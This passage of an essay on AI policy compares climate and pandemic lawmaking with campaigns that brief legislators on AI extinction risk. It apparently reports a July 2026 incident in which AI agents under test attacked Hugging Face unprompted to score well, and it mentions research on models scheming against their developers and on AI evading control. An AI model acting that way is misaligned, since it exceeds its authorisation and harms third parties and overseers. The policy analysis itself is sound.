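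Many fossil fuel and car companies fought climate policy for years and promoted doubts about the science, while the heads of leading AI companies have themselves warned lawmakers about the danger of AI. Their warnings make it harder to dismiss the danger as an invention of the industry's enemies, but they help less with passing laws. Corporate support for a cap on emissions in 2009 did not secure the Republican votes it needed, and AI companies have often opposed strict versions of the rules they once requested.

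Rules for the largest AI models would directly bind only a handful of developers, which gives them one political advantage over limits on carbon. Carbon limits affect miners, drivers and anyone who pays an electricity bill, and unions lobbied Democrats while companies lobbied Republicans. But the AI developers are rich, and many politicians now see them as essential to competing with China.

Some lessons still apply to AI despite these differences. A unanimous vote for research is weak evidence that lawmakers will accept costs later, so AI safety advocates should not treat a bill that orders a study as partial progress toward one that imposes limits. Having a proposal ready helped in Britain. So did creating a permanent body that reports to Parliament, because the government has to keep responding to the body's reports after public attention fades.

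Because AI is developing so quickly, the American sequence of research first and limits later is much riskier for AI than it was for climate. The president signed the research act almost 29 months after Hansen's testimony. If Congress took as long after Daniel Kokotajlo's testimony of September 2026, a law ordering more research would arrive in late February 2029. That is about two months after the date by which Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI research would be automated.

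## Pandemic preparedness hearings before and after COVID-19

Experts expect pandemics but cannot predict when they will occur, which makes pandemics a closer parallel to AI catastrophe than gradual climate change is. Congress has sometimes acted on pandemic warnings within weeks, but it has been much worse at funding preparation after the alarm has passed. In 2020 the United States was short of masks and tests despite 14 years of legislation on pandemic preparedness.

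### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, collapsed and died after a forced night march. Laboratories found that recruits at the base had a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and that it had spread from person to person. David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country. President Gerald Ford announced the plan on television on March 24.

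Congress held its first hearing six days later. According to the National Academies' *Swine Flu Chronology January 1976–March 1977*, the House approved the money by 354 votes to 12 and the Senate by 61 to 7. Ford signed the law 22 days after his announcement, on April 15. The hearings can't have started the programme, because Ford had already chosen it.

The most useful warning at the first hearing came from C. Joseph Stetler, a drug industry spokesman, who told a House subcommittee that vaccine makers would face liability problems and asked the government to cover them. The subcommittee unanimously approved the money without solving the problem. Sencer and Millar (2006) recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that the CDC had proposed a law in January to compensate people injured by vaccines, but an official returned the proposal with the handwritten note "This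 is not a problem."

Insurers then refused to cover the vaccine, and in July the House subcommittee shelved a bill to protect the manufacturers. In early August a mysterious illness killed people who had attended a convention in Philadelphia, and some officials suspected swine flu. Tests ruled out flu within days, and support for the bill began to fade. But Ford appealed to Congress on television, and both chambers passed a new version on August 10. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who investigated the programme for the health secretary, suggest in the National Academies' *Reflections* that the bill might never have passed without the Philadelphia outbreak. If they are right, it took an unrelated disease to get the bill through Congress, after four months of accurate warnings about insurance had failed to do so.

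Vaccination began on October 1 and reached 45 million people in ten weeks, but the epidemic never came. After their injections, some people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and officials suspended the programme on December 16. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk at about one death for every two million people vaccinated, or roughly 20 deaths. A new health secretary dismissed Sencer the following February.

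### Whether Sencer was wrong or unlucky

Sencer had argued in his memorandum that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". Thirty years later, he and Millar still thought it better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. This is a good argument for making the vaccine, but a weaker one for injecting millions of people before anyone has found a second outbreak.

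Neustadt and Fineberg thought Sencer had merged two decisions, whether to produce the vaccine and whether to vaccinate the public. Manufacturers needed an answer on production within two weeks, because they grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and the roosters were due for slaughter. The decision on mass vaccination was less urgent. The government could have stored the vaccine and announced in advance that injections would start if a second outbreak reached a certain size. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine, supported Ford's plan in March but was recommending a stockpile by May.

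The objection to a stockpile is that flu might spread faster than health workers could vaccinate people. Sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that the states could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months of a new outbreak. That looks optimistic. The actual programme vaccinated only about a fifth of the population in ten weeks, though this was partly because demand was low.

Sencer also refused to estimate the probability of a pandemic. Most of the experts he consulted thought a pandemic was less likely than not, but Ford heard only that it was a strong possibility of unknown probability. Ford therefore had no estimate to revise when months passed without another outbreak. Neustadt and Fineberg suggested asking officials who dislike giving odds to say beforehand what evidence would make them change course.

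The false alarm damaged the CDC's unusually good reputation. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that journalists had regarded the agency as "scientific above suspicion", and that it had lost its innocence. They expected people to accuse the CDC of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new in preventive medicine. The experiments on weather warnings suggest that stating a probability would have limited the damage.

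### Bird flu and the money of 2005

By 2005 a bird flu virus, H5N1, was spreading from Asia to Europe and had killed about half of the people known to have caught it. On November 1 President George W. Bush said there was no flu pandemic, but that "if history is our guide, there is reason to be concerned", according to *Bush asks $7.1 billion to prepare for flu pandemic* (2005) from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

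The Senate voted to add $8 billion for pandemic preparation a week before Bush made his request. Senator Tom Harkin of Iowa complained that Bush kept promising to ask Congress for money when "we've already done it", Connecticut Public (2005) reported. Bills from both parties already included many of the plan's ideas, so lawmakers had proposals ready when alarm grew, as they did with the AI bills of 2026. Hurricane Katrina had also just shown how badly the government could handle a disaster.

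Congress provided $3.8 billion that December and $2.3 billion the following June, together about 85 percent of Bush's request. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007) lists the amounts Congress set aside specifically for the health department's pandemic flu work.

| Fiscal year | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2004 | $50 million |
| 2005 | $182 million |
| 2006 | $5,683 million |
| 2007 | $100 million |

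The 98 percent fall in 2007 overstates the loss of interest, because the 2006 figure includes $2.3 billion that the department had requested for 2007. Much of the money was also for building vaccine factories, which a government needs to do only once. Even so, regular funding didn't replace the emergency money. In 2007 Bush vetoed two large spending bills, one with $625 million for pandemic flu and the other with $764 million. He had reasons beyond pandemic funding for both vetoes, but his administration also opposed a second attempt to provide the $625 million, arguing that its budget request for the next year was enough.

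The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 outlasted the surge in funding. It gave the federal health department the lead role in medical emergencies and created an agency, BARDA, to help develop and buy vaccines and treatments. It also required a national health security strategy every four years. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025) traces the act to the attacks of September 11, 2001, the 2005 hurricanes and the bird flu scare, which prompted assessments showing that state and local health departments were unprepared.

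H5N1 did not become a human pandemic. A different flu virus, H1N1, caused one in 2009, and it mainly affected children. When Congress renewed the act in 2013, it added measures for treating children in emergencies.

### Warnings and exercises from 2014 to 2019

An Ebola epidemic in West Africa led Congress to approve about $5.4 billion in emergency funds in December 2014. Congress responded more slowly to Zika, a virus that can cause birth defects. President Barack Obama asked for $1.9 billion in February 2016, and it took Congress more than seven months to approve $1.1 billion.

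In January 2019 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, warned the Senate Intelligence Committee in written testimony that the United States remained vulnerable to a flu pandemic or another large outbreak. News coverage of the hearing focused on his disagreements with President Trump over Iran and North Korea.

That year the health department also ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which a flu virus from China killed 586,000 Americans. It showed that federal agencies were unsure who was in charge and that the country could not make enough protective equipment. In October the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners held another exercise, Event 201, about a new coronavirus.

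Congress renewed the preparedness act in June 2019, giving more attention to infectious diseases after Ebola and Zika. COVID-19 appeared about six months later. The CDC's first test kits were faulty, and hospitals ran short of masks. The national stockpile had given out about 85 million high-filtration masks during the 2009 pandemic, and the government had never replaced most of them. The 2019 exercises came too late to fix this, but officials had known about the shortfall for a decade.

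The standing institutions did better. The 2006 act had created BARDA, which could finance vaccines and treatments quickly. The Global Health Technologies Coalition (2026), which lobbies for such research, counts at least 127 COVID-19 products that the agency helped advance. The act therefore made a difference in 2020, even though the country was not ready.

### After COVID-19

In late 2022 Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which gave a legal basis to some programmes that health agencies had improvised during the pandemic, including outbreak forecasting at the CDC. It did not provide the $88.2 billion over five years that President Joe Biden had requested (White House, 2022). The Hill's *Biden proposes $81.7 billion in spending to prepare for future pandemics*, which covers the health department's share of the request, notes that Congress had not acted on an earlier $65 billion plan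 either. Lawmakers had just removed about $15 billion for COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments from a spending bill because they disagreed about how to pay for it.

Congress did not fund the $88.2 billion request. A year later the administration asked for $20 billion, according to *FY 2024 President's Request*, a summary from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

Many provisions of the preparedness act expired in September 2023, although renewing them was not especially controversial. A Senate committee had approved a renewal by 17 votes to 3 that July, according to the American Hospital Association's *Senate committee advances bill to reauthorize preparedness programs* (2023). But House leaders wanted a narrower bill that left out drug shortages. Axios (2024) also blamed repeated government funding deadlines. In December 2024 negotiators put a renewal into a temporary spending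 bill, but Congress removed it before the final vote.

The lapse had limited effect. Most of the expired provisions authorised spending, and Congress can fund a programme after its authorisation expires, as it did with the main grants to hospitals and health departments. Congress also extended seven provisions until September 30, 2025. The preparedness office still exists, and in 2026 a Senate committee approved a nominee to lead it, as reported in CIDRAP's *Nominees to lead CDC, pandemic preparedness office move forward*. However, an expired authorisation makes a programme easier to cut, and the Trump administration proposed eliminating some of the office's programmes in its 2026 budget.

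At a hearing on preparing for the next pandemic on November 14, 2024, Brad Wenstrup said that the House's special subcommittee on the pandemic, which he chaired, had held 25 hearings and conducted 38 interviews in two years, according to Rev's *House Committee on Pandemic Preparedness 11/14/24* (2024). Congress still dropped the renewal about a month later. But much of the subcommittee's work was about what had gone wrong, and other committees were responsible for the renewal.

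Representatives Lori Trahan and Neal Dunn introduced a new renewal bill on November 24, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026). Trahan also leads the FRONTIER Act on AI. The two had been collecting comments since at least February, and they have until the current Congress ends in early January to get the bill passed. Three years after the act's main provisions expired, and after COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, the renewal has only reached the third stage of policy uptake.

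### Panic, neglect and the voters

Public health experts describe a cycle of panic and neglect. An outbreak brings emergency money, interest fades when it ends, and preparations decay until the next one. One explanation is that voters reward politicians for helping after a disaster but not for preventing one.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with data on natural disasters such as storms, floods and earthquakes. They compared federal spending in about 3,100 American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for each county's usual voting and for national swings, so the results depend on how a county's vote changed when federal spending there rose or fell.

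An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person raised the vote for the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. The government's priorities matched these incentives, with preparedness spending falling from 28 cents to 5 cents for every dollar of relief between the 1988 and 2004 election cycles.

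Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a dollar of preparedness was worth about $15 in avoided damage. They reached this figure in three steps:

1. When preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles was 1 percent higher, damage in the current cycle was about 0.105 percent lower.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this saved about $49 million. The extra 1 percent of spending cost $6.7 million, which gives a saving of $7.37 per dollar in one cycle.
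3. The benefits continue in later cycles. Healy and Malhotra assumed that the protection wears out by 6 percent a year and discounted future savings by 4 percent a year, which brought the total to about $15.

The estimate is imprecise, since the margin of error in the first step alone allows a total from about $3 to $27. It is also an average for past projects, and Healy and Malhotra expected additional projects to save somewhat less because governments tend to fund the most urgent work first. The $15 figure is not a valid estimate for vaccines or AI safety. But even $3 would be a good return, so the failure to spend more needs a political explanation.

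Timing may matter less here than the title suggests. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward direct payments for prevention. The COVID-19 response fits this account. Congress approved more than $4 trillion in relief, much of it in payments to people and businesses, but would not provide about 2 percent of that to prepare for the next pandemic.

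The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of a 2022 article by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that voters are more interested in preparedness than legislators think. Both findings could be true, because people may approve of preparedness without knowing which politician funded it.

### What the warnings achieved

Pandemic warnings helped produce standing offices, a larger stockpile, hospital grants and clear legal authority, but they did not secure steady funding or make the country ready in 2020. Offices and legal powers survive neglect better than supplies because they continue until someone abolishes them, while masks expire and need replacing.

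Testimony had less influence than even this record suggests. The Congressional Research Service links every major version of the preparedness law to events that had already happened, including hurricanes, H1N1, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19. The partial exception is bird flu in 2005, when Congress spent billions preparing for a pandemic that had not begun, although the virus was already killing people abroad. Experts seem to have had more influence on what Congress built than on when it acted.

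A permanent body can also stop working without being abolished. The 2019 renewal gave legal authority to a presidential advisory council on antibiotic-resistant bacteria. By February 2026, the council had not met for about a year, according to the American Society for Microbiology.

### Base rates, victims and lobbies

Pandemic experts can point to a historical record whose dates lawmakers can check. There have been five flu or COVID-19 pandemics since 1918, not counting the mild Russian flu of 1977, or about one every 22 years. If that rate continues, the chance of another within ten years is about 37 percent. Five events are few, though, and experts have interpreted them differently. Sencer and Millar note that in 1976 the virologist Edwin Kilbourne saw an 11-year cycle, and that a 2005 newspaper editorial said the country might be due for a pandemic after 37 years without one.

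AI has had incidents but no catastrophe, so it has no such rate. The lack of a catastrophe so far is not very reassuring, because even if the risk had been 20 percent a year since ChatGPT's release four years ago, there would have been a 41 percent chance of avoiding one. AI systems have also changed so much in that time that the early years are a poor guide to future risk.

Lawmakers have also seen pandemics harm people. Many have lost a relative to flu or COVID-19, and Congress could write children's needs into the 2013 renewal because it had just seen children fall ill. The victim of the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, was a company. People who warn about AI therefore have to persuade lawmakers about a kind of harm that none of them has seen. If pandemic laws are a guide, lawmakers' first law after an AI disaster will mainly address that disaster's particular features.

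Pandemic preparedness also has supporters who benefit financially. The American Hospital Association wanted Congress to at least double a $385 million hospital programme, and drug companies sell vaccines to the stockpile. Few businesses lose anything from such spending. Strict AI rules, by contrast, have rich opponents, and the firms that would gain from them, such as safety auditors, are still small. Since Congress let even the pandemic law lapse, AI safety advocates cannot count on bipartisan goodwill to sustain a programme.

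Many AI rules have the advantage of needing little public money. A duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident costs the government almost nothing and can stay in force indefinitely unless legislators set an expiry date. The cycle of neglect would be a greater threat to a federal testing programme like the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which would need staff and computing power every year.

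The idea of a trigger from 1976 is harder to apply to AI. Neustadt and Fineberg accepted that a government might have to wait for deaths somewhere in the world before vaccinating everyone, because nobody could tell in advance how severe a new flu would be. Waiting for deaths makes less sense if the first serious loss of control over AI could be irreversible. An AI trigger would have to be an earlier sign, such as a model evading its developer's controls during testing, and lawmakers would have to agree on it before they knew whether it was reliable.

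## What people who brief lawmakers on AI risk report

The fullest public record of private briefings about AI catastrophe comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to ban the development of superintelligence. Its staff persuaded 125 British lawmakers to support a statement that mentions human extinction, a much stronger result than insiders had predicted. Parliament has not passed any law that ControlAI asked for.

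### A statement with the word "extinction" in it

Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with the UK's legislatures, gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, usually with a colleague. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that lawmakers attended 126 of them and only staff attended the other 14. About 42 percent of the sample were MPs, 35 percent were members of the House of Lords, and 22 percent came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

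ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament at first and relied heavily on cold emails. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. Many liked having a place to ask "silly questions". They were always polite, so García Martínez learned to ignore compliments and look for actions, such as introducing a colleague or supporting the campaign publicly.

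ControlAI asked each lawmaker to support a short statement. Its signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, praise specialised AI, warn that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to deliver the binding regulation it has promised. Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early on told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

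They were wrong, but the statement is easier to sign than it sounds. A signatory agrees that experts have warned of extinction, which is true even if the experts are mistaken. The statement's own claim about the danger is about security. A Labour MP could also support its request without going beyond party policy, because Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, as the House of Lords Library notes.

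*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation by the forum user lgonza and a co-writer, reports that the statement had 125 supporters by May 5, 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two chambers, and 32 in the other legislatures. About 48.5 percent of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting, according to the evaluation. A year earlier, García Martínez had put the rate at one in three.

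The 48.5 percent figure covers only people who accepted a meeting, so it doesn't mean that half of Parliament would sign if asked. It also doesn't account for all the signatures. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, which would produce about 80 signatures at that rate. Unless many meetings included several lawmakers, at least 40 or so people signed without being persuaded at a meeting.

Some of them may have heard about the campaign from colleagues. García Martínez reports that early supporters were hard to find, but that after 40 or 50 had signed, they began making introductions and the message spread "faster and faster". Signing later slowed. ControlAI passed 100 signatures in December 2025, after about a year, or roughly eight a month, and then added about five a month over the next five months. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national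 and global security threat*, still put the total at more than 125. ControlAI may have been running out of people who were easy to persuade, or its staff may have turned to legislation.

### Debates in the Lords and a shutdown power

Some supporters did more than sign. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. The first discussed a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about autonomous AI that might evade human control. Parallel Parliament (2026) records a peer asking the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. According to Government of Canada Publications, a witness at a Canadian parliamentary committee made two of these requests in similar words. The similarity suggests a common source, quite possibly ControlAI, which has campaigned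 for these measures in both countries.

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment known as NC12 to a government bill on cyber security. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs from three parties backed it. The text in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let ministers gain the power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

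- Something had compromised an important computer network.
- An AI system running in a data centre had caused or contributed to this.
- The result posed a "catastrophic risk", such as large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life.

Data centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular drills. The minister would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could have cancelled some emergency measures. The government would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence.

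The attack on Hugging Face four months later made a gap in NC12 more obvious. NC12 covered AI available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so it might not have covered agents that a company was still testing internally, as OpenAI was.

The House of Commons considered NC12 on June 16 alongside other proposed clauses. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that MPs rejected one of the other clauses, about reliance on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77. The bill then went to the Lords and had still not passed by the end of November. NC12 does not appear to have made it into the bill. A government summary of November 30 describes reporting deadlines and fines but no power to shut down AI.

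### The bill to ban superintelligence

On September 8 Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it would make developing superintelligence a crime punishable by large fines or prison, restrict work leading up to it, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. The bill defines superintelligence partly by its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Officials would not have to measure intelligence under this definition, but they would have to judge what a system could do to a government before it was finished.

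More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support of the bill. Parliament scheduled its second reading, when MPs debate a bill's general principles, for November 13 (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel had used a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Such bills seldom pass without the government's help, which it declined to give. The bill counts as the third stage of policy uptake, but an MP in Britain can reach that stage with very little support.

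Ministers took the subject seriously but rejected the remedy. The day before Sobel's speech, the AI minister told Parliament about several incidents over the summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). Later that month, the government told a peer that existing regulators oversee most AI "at the point of use" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A weakness of that approach is that loss of control could happen before anybody uses the product.

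Narayan also claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there and the country lacked the necessary energy and data centres. A lawyer interviewed in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought this overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue over training on unlicensed material, but the training is unlikely to be a crime, and a developer with enough money could buy licences.

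Burnham went further on November 30, when he said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that humans must always keep control of AI and warned that systems able to improve themselves would be a "dangerous tipping point". He promised to seek an international agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and set up a cabinet committee on AI, but did not propose a ban.

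ControlAI had asked for G20 talks, so it could reasonably claim that Burnham adopted one of its requests. But he attributed his concern to conversations with company heads and the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. He also mentioned a recent attack on a government department that may have involved AI. ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office by February 2026, before Burnham took over. The campaign may have made his position easier to take, but the incidents and official advice explain it at least as well.

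### Canada and the United States

ControlAI's Canadian work has been quicker. It is led by Samuel Buteau, a former AI safety scientist at the research institute Mila. ControlAI reports briefing more than 120 MPs and senators, over a quarter of the Canadian Parliament, in just over nine months. More than 30 have backed a statement that goes further than the British one by asking for an international "trust but verify" system to prohibit superintelligence. One MP signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois, a party in the Commons, according to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*.

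Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings. Miotti, who founded ControlAI, testified at them, as did Buteau and several people from allied organisations. The hearings are therefore good evidence that the briefings won attention, but weak evidence that independent experts agreed with the campaign. A legislator who didn't know about the earlier briefings could easily mistake the hearings for a sign of independent agreement.

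At one Canadian committee, the Bloc MP Luc Thériault summed up what he had heard by calling AI "a monster in the making", according to openparliament.ca, and then asked how to regulate it. He also complained that the minister responsible for AI did not want to meet the committee. As in Britain, the campaign had found it easier to reach legislators than the people who run the government.

In about nine months, ControlAI's US staff, equivalent to about 1.2 full-time employees, met 18 members of Congress (roughly 3 percent of the voting members) and staff from more than 90 congressional offices. ControlAI was also promoting a ban in the United States when Senator Bernie Sanders announced his own in September, but their shared goal does not show that its briefings influenced him.

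### Was it one of the fastest campaigns in Britain?

An evaluation by lgonza and a co-writer compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest at recruiting lawmakers. They disclose a conflict of interest, since both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI also commented on their draft.

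The comparison also mixes very different commitments, including joining a parliamentary group, signing an online pledge as a local councillor, and promising to vote with the climate in mind. ControlAI's count of supporters includes peers and members of the smaller legislatures, while some rivals counted only MPs. The table uses the evaluation's figures but counts only MPs. ControlAI's number is an estimate based on the even split between MPs and peers among its Westminster supporters.

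| Campaign | What MPs agreed to | MPs | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | A statement on AI risk | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | About 87 |
| The Big Ask | A motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

By this measure, ControlAI recruited MPs about as fast as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two campaigns. But only about three ControlAI staff worked on British lawmakers, compared with an estimated 10 to 20 for the Big Ask, so each recruited about as many MPs a year as a Big Ask staff member did on the highest estimate. The estimates per staff member for Zero Hour and the People's Pledge are higher.

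ControlAI did have a harder subject, since few MPs had heard of superintelligence, while climate change and EU membership were familiar political issues when those campaigns began. Getting signatures from 46 MPs, starting from zero, is impressive. But it does not support the evaluation's conclusion that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. That would require an estimate of how much a signature reduces the risk, and nobody has one. The Big Ask's supporters could point to a binding law after three and a half years.

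ControlAI also had no control group. García Martínez acknowledges that deepfakes and the speed of AI development made lawmakers more receptive. ControlAI could have separated its own effect from these by first inviting a randomly chosen half of a list of lawmakers, then comparing what both halves said in Parliament before inviting the rest. It can't meet everybody at once, so this would have added little work.

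### The meetings that campaigners did not get

lgonza and a co-writer counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its DeepMind laboratory had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices combined.

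These numbers do not show that companies dictated policy, as the evaluation notes. Ministers have to discuss data centres, jobs and public contracts with the companies involved, and some of those meetings may have had nothing to do with safety. ControlAI also concentrated on backbenchers. That is a disadvantage in Britain, where the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, so a campaign can persuade a hundred legislators and still depend on a minister who has heard mainly from the industry.

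Several lawmakers told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. Meeting an organisation that warns about those risks helps, but hearing from advocates on both sides does not replace neutral advice.

### How openly to talk about extinction

People who want lawmakers to act on AI disagree about what to say first. Some lead with the risk of extinction because they think it matters most. Others start with national security, recent incidents or harms people already experience.

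García Martínez argues for saying it openly. Lawmakers talk to one another, so an adviser who tells Conservatives one thing and Labour members another will eventually lose the trust of both. A supporter who has heard only a softened version also can't defend the real one in public. Early advice to soften a message may also be wrong, as the staffers' prediction was. García Martínez would want far more evidence than objections from a handful of conversations before changing a campaign's central message.

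The 125 signatures on the British statement show that a statement mentioning extinction can attract considerable support. They don't show whether this approach works better, because ControlAI never tested a version without the word "extinction". That version might have attracted more signatures, or fewer and from people who cared less.

MI5's head, Ken McCallum, was more cautious in the speech that prompted the first Lords debate. He said that he would choose his words carefully "given the risk of hype and scaremongering" and that he was not forecasting a film plot, but that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm. The House of Lords Library quotes the passage at length. A security official can put the subject on the agenda this way without asking anyone to accept an estimate of the risk of human extinction, and governments already have agencies and laws for security threats.

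ControlAI also uses the security argument. Its amendment described superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability" (ControlAI, *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). Sobel told MPs that superintelligence would be like a rogue power inside Britain's data centres. So the dispute is partly about order and emphasis. A witness can honestly begin with security if the risk of extinction also comes up.

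A security argument is risky because supporters may draw a different conclusion from it than the people making it intended. Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a threat, with guardrails, and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. Both goals make sense if the problem is dependence on foreign technology, but building more AI at home could make things worse if the problem is that nobody can control superintelligence.

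Lawmakers can check incidents, which makes them useful to cite. García Martínez recommends concrete examples because most people's experience of AI is unimpressive; one staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. But a law passed in response to incidents may cover little beyond the most recent one, as with pandemic laws.

Present harms are the easiest to connect to voters. Breese describes British legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harms, such as damage to mental health and a false AI-generated intelligence report that could have led to fighting. The main objection to leading with present harms is that it can be dishonest. If a researcher mainly fears extinction but talks only about deepfakes, lawmakers may pass a good law on deepfakes and believe they have dealt with the researcher's main concern.

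No randomised trial has compared how these approaches work on lawmakers. On the available evidence, an honest witness can mention extinction without losing much, and probably does best to pair it with something lawmakers can check.

### Whether researchers should become advocates

García Martínez quotes a writer called Mass_Driver, who estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and argued that the field should focus mainly on advocacy. In Mass_Driver's view, the main obstacle is AI companies' bad incentives, which another paper will not change. Mass_Driver had met staff in at least five congressional offices who didn't know that existing whistleblower laws failed to cover AI developers, a gap in knowledge that one conversation could fix.

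The argument is strong where the facts are settled but lawmakers don't know them, and weaker where the facts are in dispute. Because researchers have tested AI agents and published the results, advocates can explain to lawmakers that the agents misbehave. García Martínez suggests showing lawmakers an Apollo Research study of models that scheme against their developers, which lobbying could not have replaced. Burnham, too, cited the government's technical institute when he changed his emphasis.

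Scientists have reason to worry that advocacy will harm their judgement and reputation. A scientist who has campaigned for a ban for two years will find it harder to publish a result suggesting that AI is easier to control than expected. Campaigning for a living may also damage a scientist's credibility, which the experiment with a single social media post did not test.

Silence also has a drawback, because if every worried researcher refuses to recommend anything, companies and full-time campaigners will write the proposals. A sensible compromise is for researchers to recommend specific measures while staying at institutions that would let them publish inconvenient results. García Martínez adds that technical training is no obstacle to briefing lawmakers, and that ControlAI has spent months thinking through some of the hard questions lawmakers asked.

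### Rewriting a five-minute statement

Suppose a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 20 percent has five minutes before a Senate committee. An invented but fairly typical opening might be:

> I think there is a 20 percent chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Those odds are worse than Russian roulette, and everyone on Earth is at risk. The labs are racing towards misaligned superintelligence, and nobody has solved alignment. Every serious person I know is terrified. Congress must act, and we may have only three years.

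A senator can do very little with this statement, though the researcher may believe every word of it. The number has no definition or time frame, two of the terms need explaining, and "act" is too vague. The senator also can't tell who pays the researcher. The version below gives the claim, the evidence, the uncertainty, a request and the researcher's interests, in that order.

> AI companies are building systems that they cannot reliably control. If they go on to build systems far more capable than people, I think everyone on Earth could die. In July, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI took days to find out. The agents seem to have been trying to do well on a test, and they did not physically hurt anyone. But they went far beyond their instructions, and their scores on earlier safety tests had looked acceptable.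 I put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 20 years at about 20 percent. This is my judgement, and nobody can measure it. Some researchers I respect say less than 1 percent, because they expect companies to fix these faults as the systems improve. I would lower my own figure if companies could predict when their agents will misbehave. I ask you to make the largest developers tell the government within 72 hours when one of their systems breaks into computers without permission, including during internal tests and even if nobody gets hurt. This would not make superintelligence safe. I also think nobody should build superintelligence until we know how to control it, and I would support a treaty to prevent that. I own no shares in AI companies, but I worked for one until 2024, and a foundation that campaigns for stricter AI rules pays a third of my salary.

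This takes about two and a half minutes to read aloud, which leaves time for a second piece of evidence. The witness still mentions extinction, gives the same 20 percent figure and admits to wanting much more than they request. Some reasons for the changes are stronger than others.

| Change | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Asks for something specific | Experiments, mostly on health messages, in which fear worked better alongside an effective remedy. García Martínez agrees, after a lawmaker interrupted a briefing to ask what to do |
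| Admits uncertainty, with numbers | Experiments with the public, in which a numerical range cost little trust |
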